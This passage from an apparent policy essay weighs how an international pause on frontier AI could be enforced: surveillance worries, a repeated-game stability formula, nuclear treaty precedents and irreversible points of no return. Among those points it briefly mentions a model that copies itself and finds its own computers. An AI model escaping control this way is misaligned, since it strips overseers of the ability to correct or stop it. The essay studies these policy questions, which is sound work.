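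Holliday and Fithian studied only a pause that the United States and China would both want if each could verify that the other was keeping to it. Holliday thinks the United States could stop alone for a while to interest China in an agreement. Fithian says that if China refused, other countries could slow it considerably by withholding equipment, but that forcing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one.

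### Whether enforcement needs a surveillance state

Hodak's objection that a pause would need a surveillance state is fairly weak in the early stages of one. Frontier training happens in a few enormous buildings, and companies already report their chips to the tax authorities because doing so saves them a lot of money. Inspecting those buildings is more like regulating nuclear plants than watching citizens.

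Scher and colleagues concede that a government could misuse parts of their treaty, including its central data centres and its tracking of researchers. They would reduce this danger with narrow legal powers, shared international control and openness about how governments use those powers. They also argue that superintelligence could create a far worse danger by leaving between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This comparison will persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Someone who agrees with Newport that scaling can't produce it would see the treaty as giving the state new powers for little benefit.

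The objection gets stronger the longer a pause lasts. If training kept getting more efficient, governments would eventually have to watch home computers, which Scher and colleagues say would be wrong even if it were possible. Limits on research could postpone this, but governments would then have to track what scientists are working on. One way to stop AI from doing the research is to have software examine every user's prompts and the model's answers. Unless that software were very limited in what it recorded and reported, it would come close to what Hodak fears.

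### Whether states would keep the agreement

Each government might also expect to gain by cheating. Eichengreen and colleagues answer that governments are playing a repeated game, in which a country that cheats today loses the benefits of cooperation later. In a standard version of such a game, let *G* be the immediate gain from cheating and *L* the yearly loss after the agreement collapses. If leaders value each year at a fraction *δ* of the year before, they will keep the agreement when

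*G* < *L* × *δ* / (1 − *δ*)

If *δ* is 0.9, the future losses count as much as nine years of *L*, but if *δ* is 0.5, they count as much as only one year. Impatient leaders will therefore cheat for a much smaller gain.

The formula assumes that others will notice the cheating and can still respond. If a secret project produced a superintelligence that gave its owner permanent control, there would be no later rounds to punish anyone in. Inspectors would have to detect the project before it succeeded, and whether they could again depends on breakout time. *G* also depends on what leaders believe. A government that expected to lose control of a superintelligence would see little to gain from building one, so the agreement would be most stable if leaders on both sides shared MIRI's fears. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried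 enough to agree to a halt.

Critics and supporters of a stop both point to nuclear arms control. In August 2026, the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argued that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had failed, because there were five recognised nuclear powers when countries ratified it and four more countries have acquired the bomb since. The article says others held back mainly because America promised to defend its allies. Scher and colleagues reply that the treaty has 191 members and that people generally credit it with keeping the number of nuclear powers lower than it might have been.

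Both accounts can be right, but the record is less encouraging for AI. Scher and colleagues say that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once, so by their standard even one failure would be too many, let alone four. The START treaties are a better precedent for inspections. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other closely monitor their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. An AI agreement would need similar access to military data centres, which governments may be even less willing to open.

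### How governments could lose the ability to stop

Some supporters of scaling might accept a stop later, if the danger became clearer. Barnett identifies 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to impose one before then. He considers four of these reversible, including lobbying by AI companies and a refusal to allow foreign inspectors. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to owners nobody can trace.

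The other five would be almost impossible to reverse. Governments can't make researchers forget a more efficient training method, or a new approach that needs far fewer chips. They also can't reliably undo the creation or public release of a catastrophically dangerous model, or the escape of one that can copy itself and find its own computers.

A developer that deleted a dangerous model couldn't prove to other countries that no copy remained. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to control small computers as well as the largest data centres.

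Barnett would let people keep using existing models because he doesn't consider them catastrophically dangerous. But his definition of catastrophically dangerous includes models that can substantially help to develop one that could do catastrophic harm directly. If today's models already give that kind of help, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest they may, a government would have to restrict their use to make a stop reliable. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to stop at the present level and keep the models in general use.

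Nobody knows in advance where these points of no return are, so Barnett wants governments to prepare early. They could track chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it. They could also limit chip-making equipment to a few countries, pay for better monitoring tools, and exchange information with rivals. These measures would give governments more knowledge of the industry and more power over it, but wouldn't stop anyone from training a model.

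Time may be short even if they begin immediately. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. At the slowest rate of progress in the table, a training run of 10^24 FLOP could match today's frontier by about August 2032. A pause that began now would have to rely on human inspectors and limits on research for most of that time.
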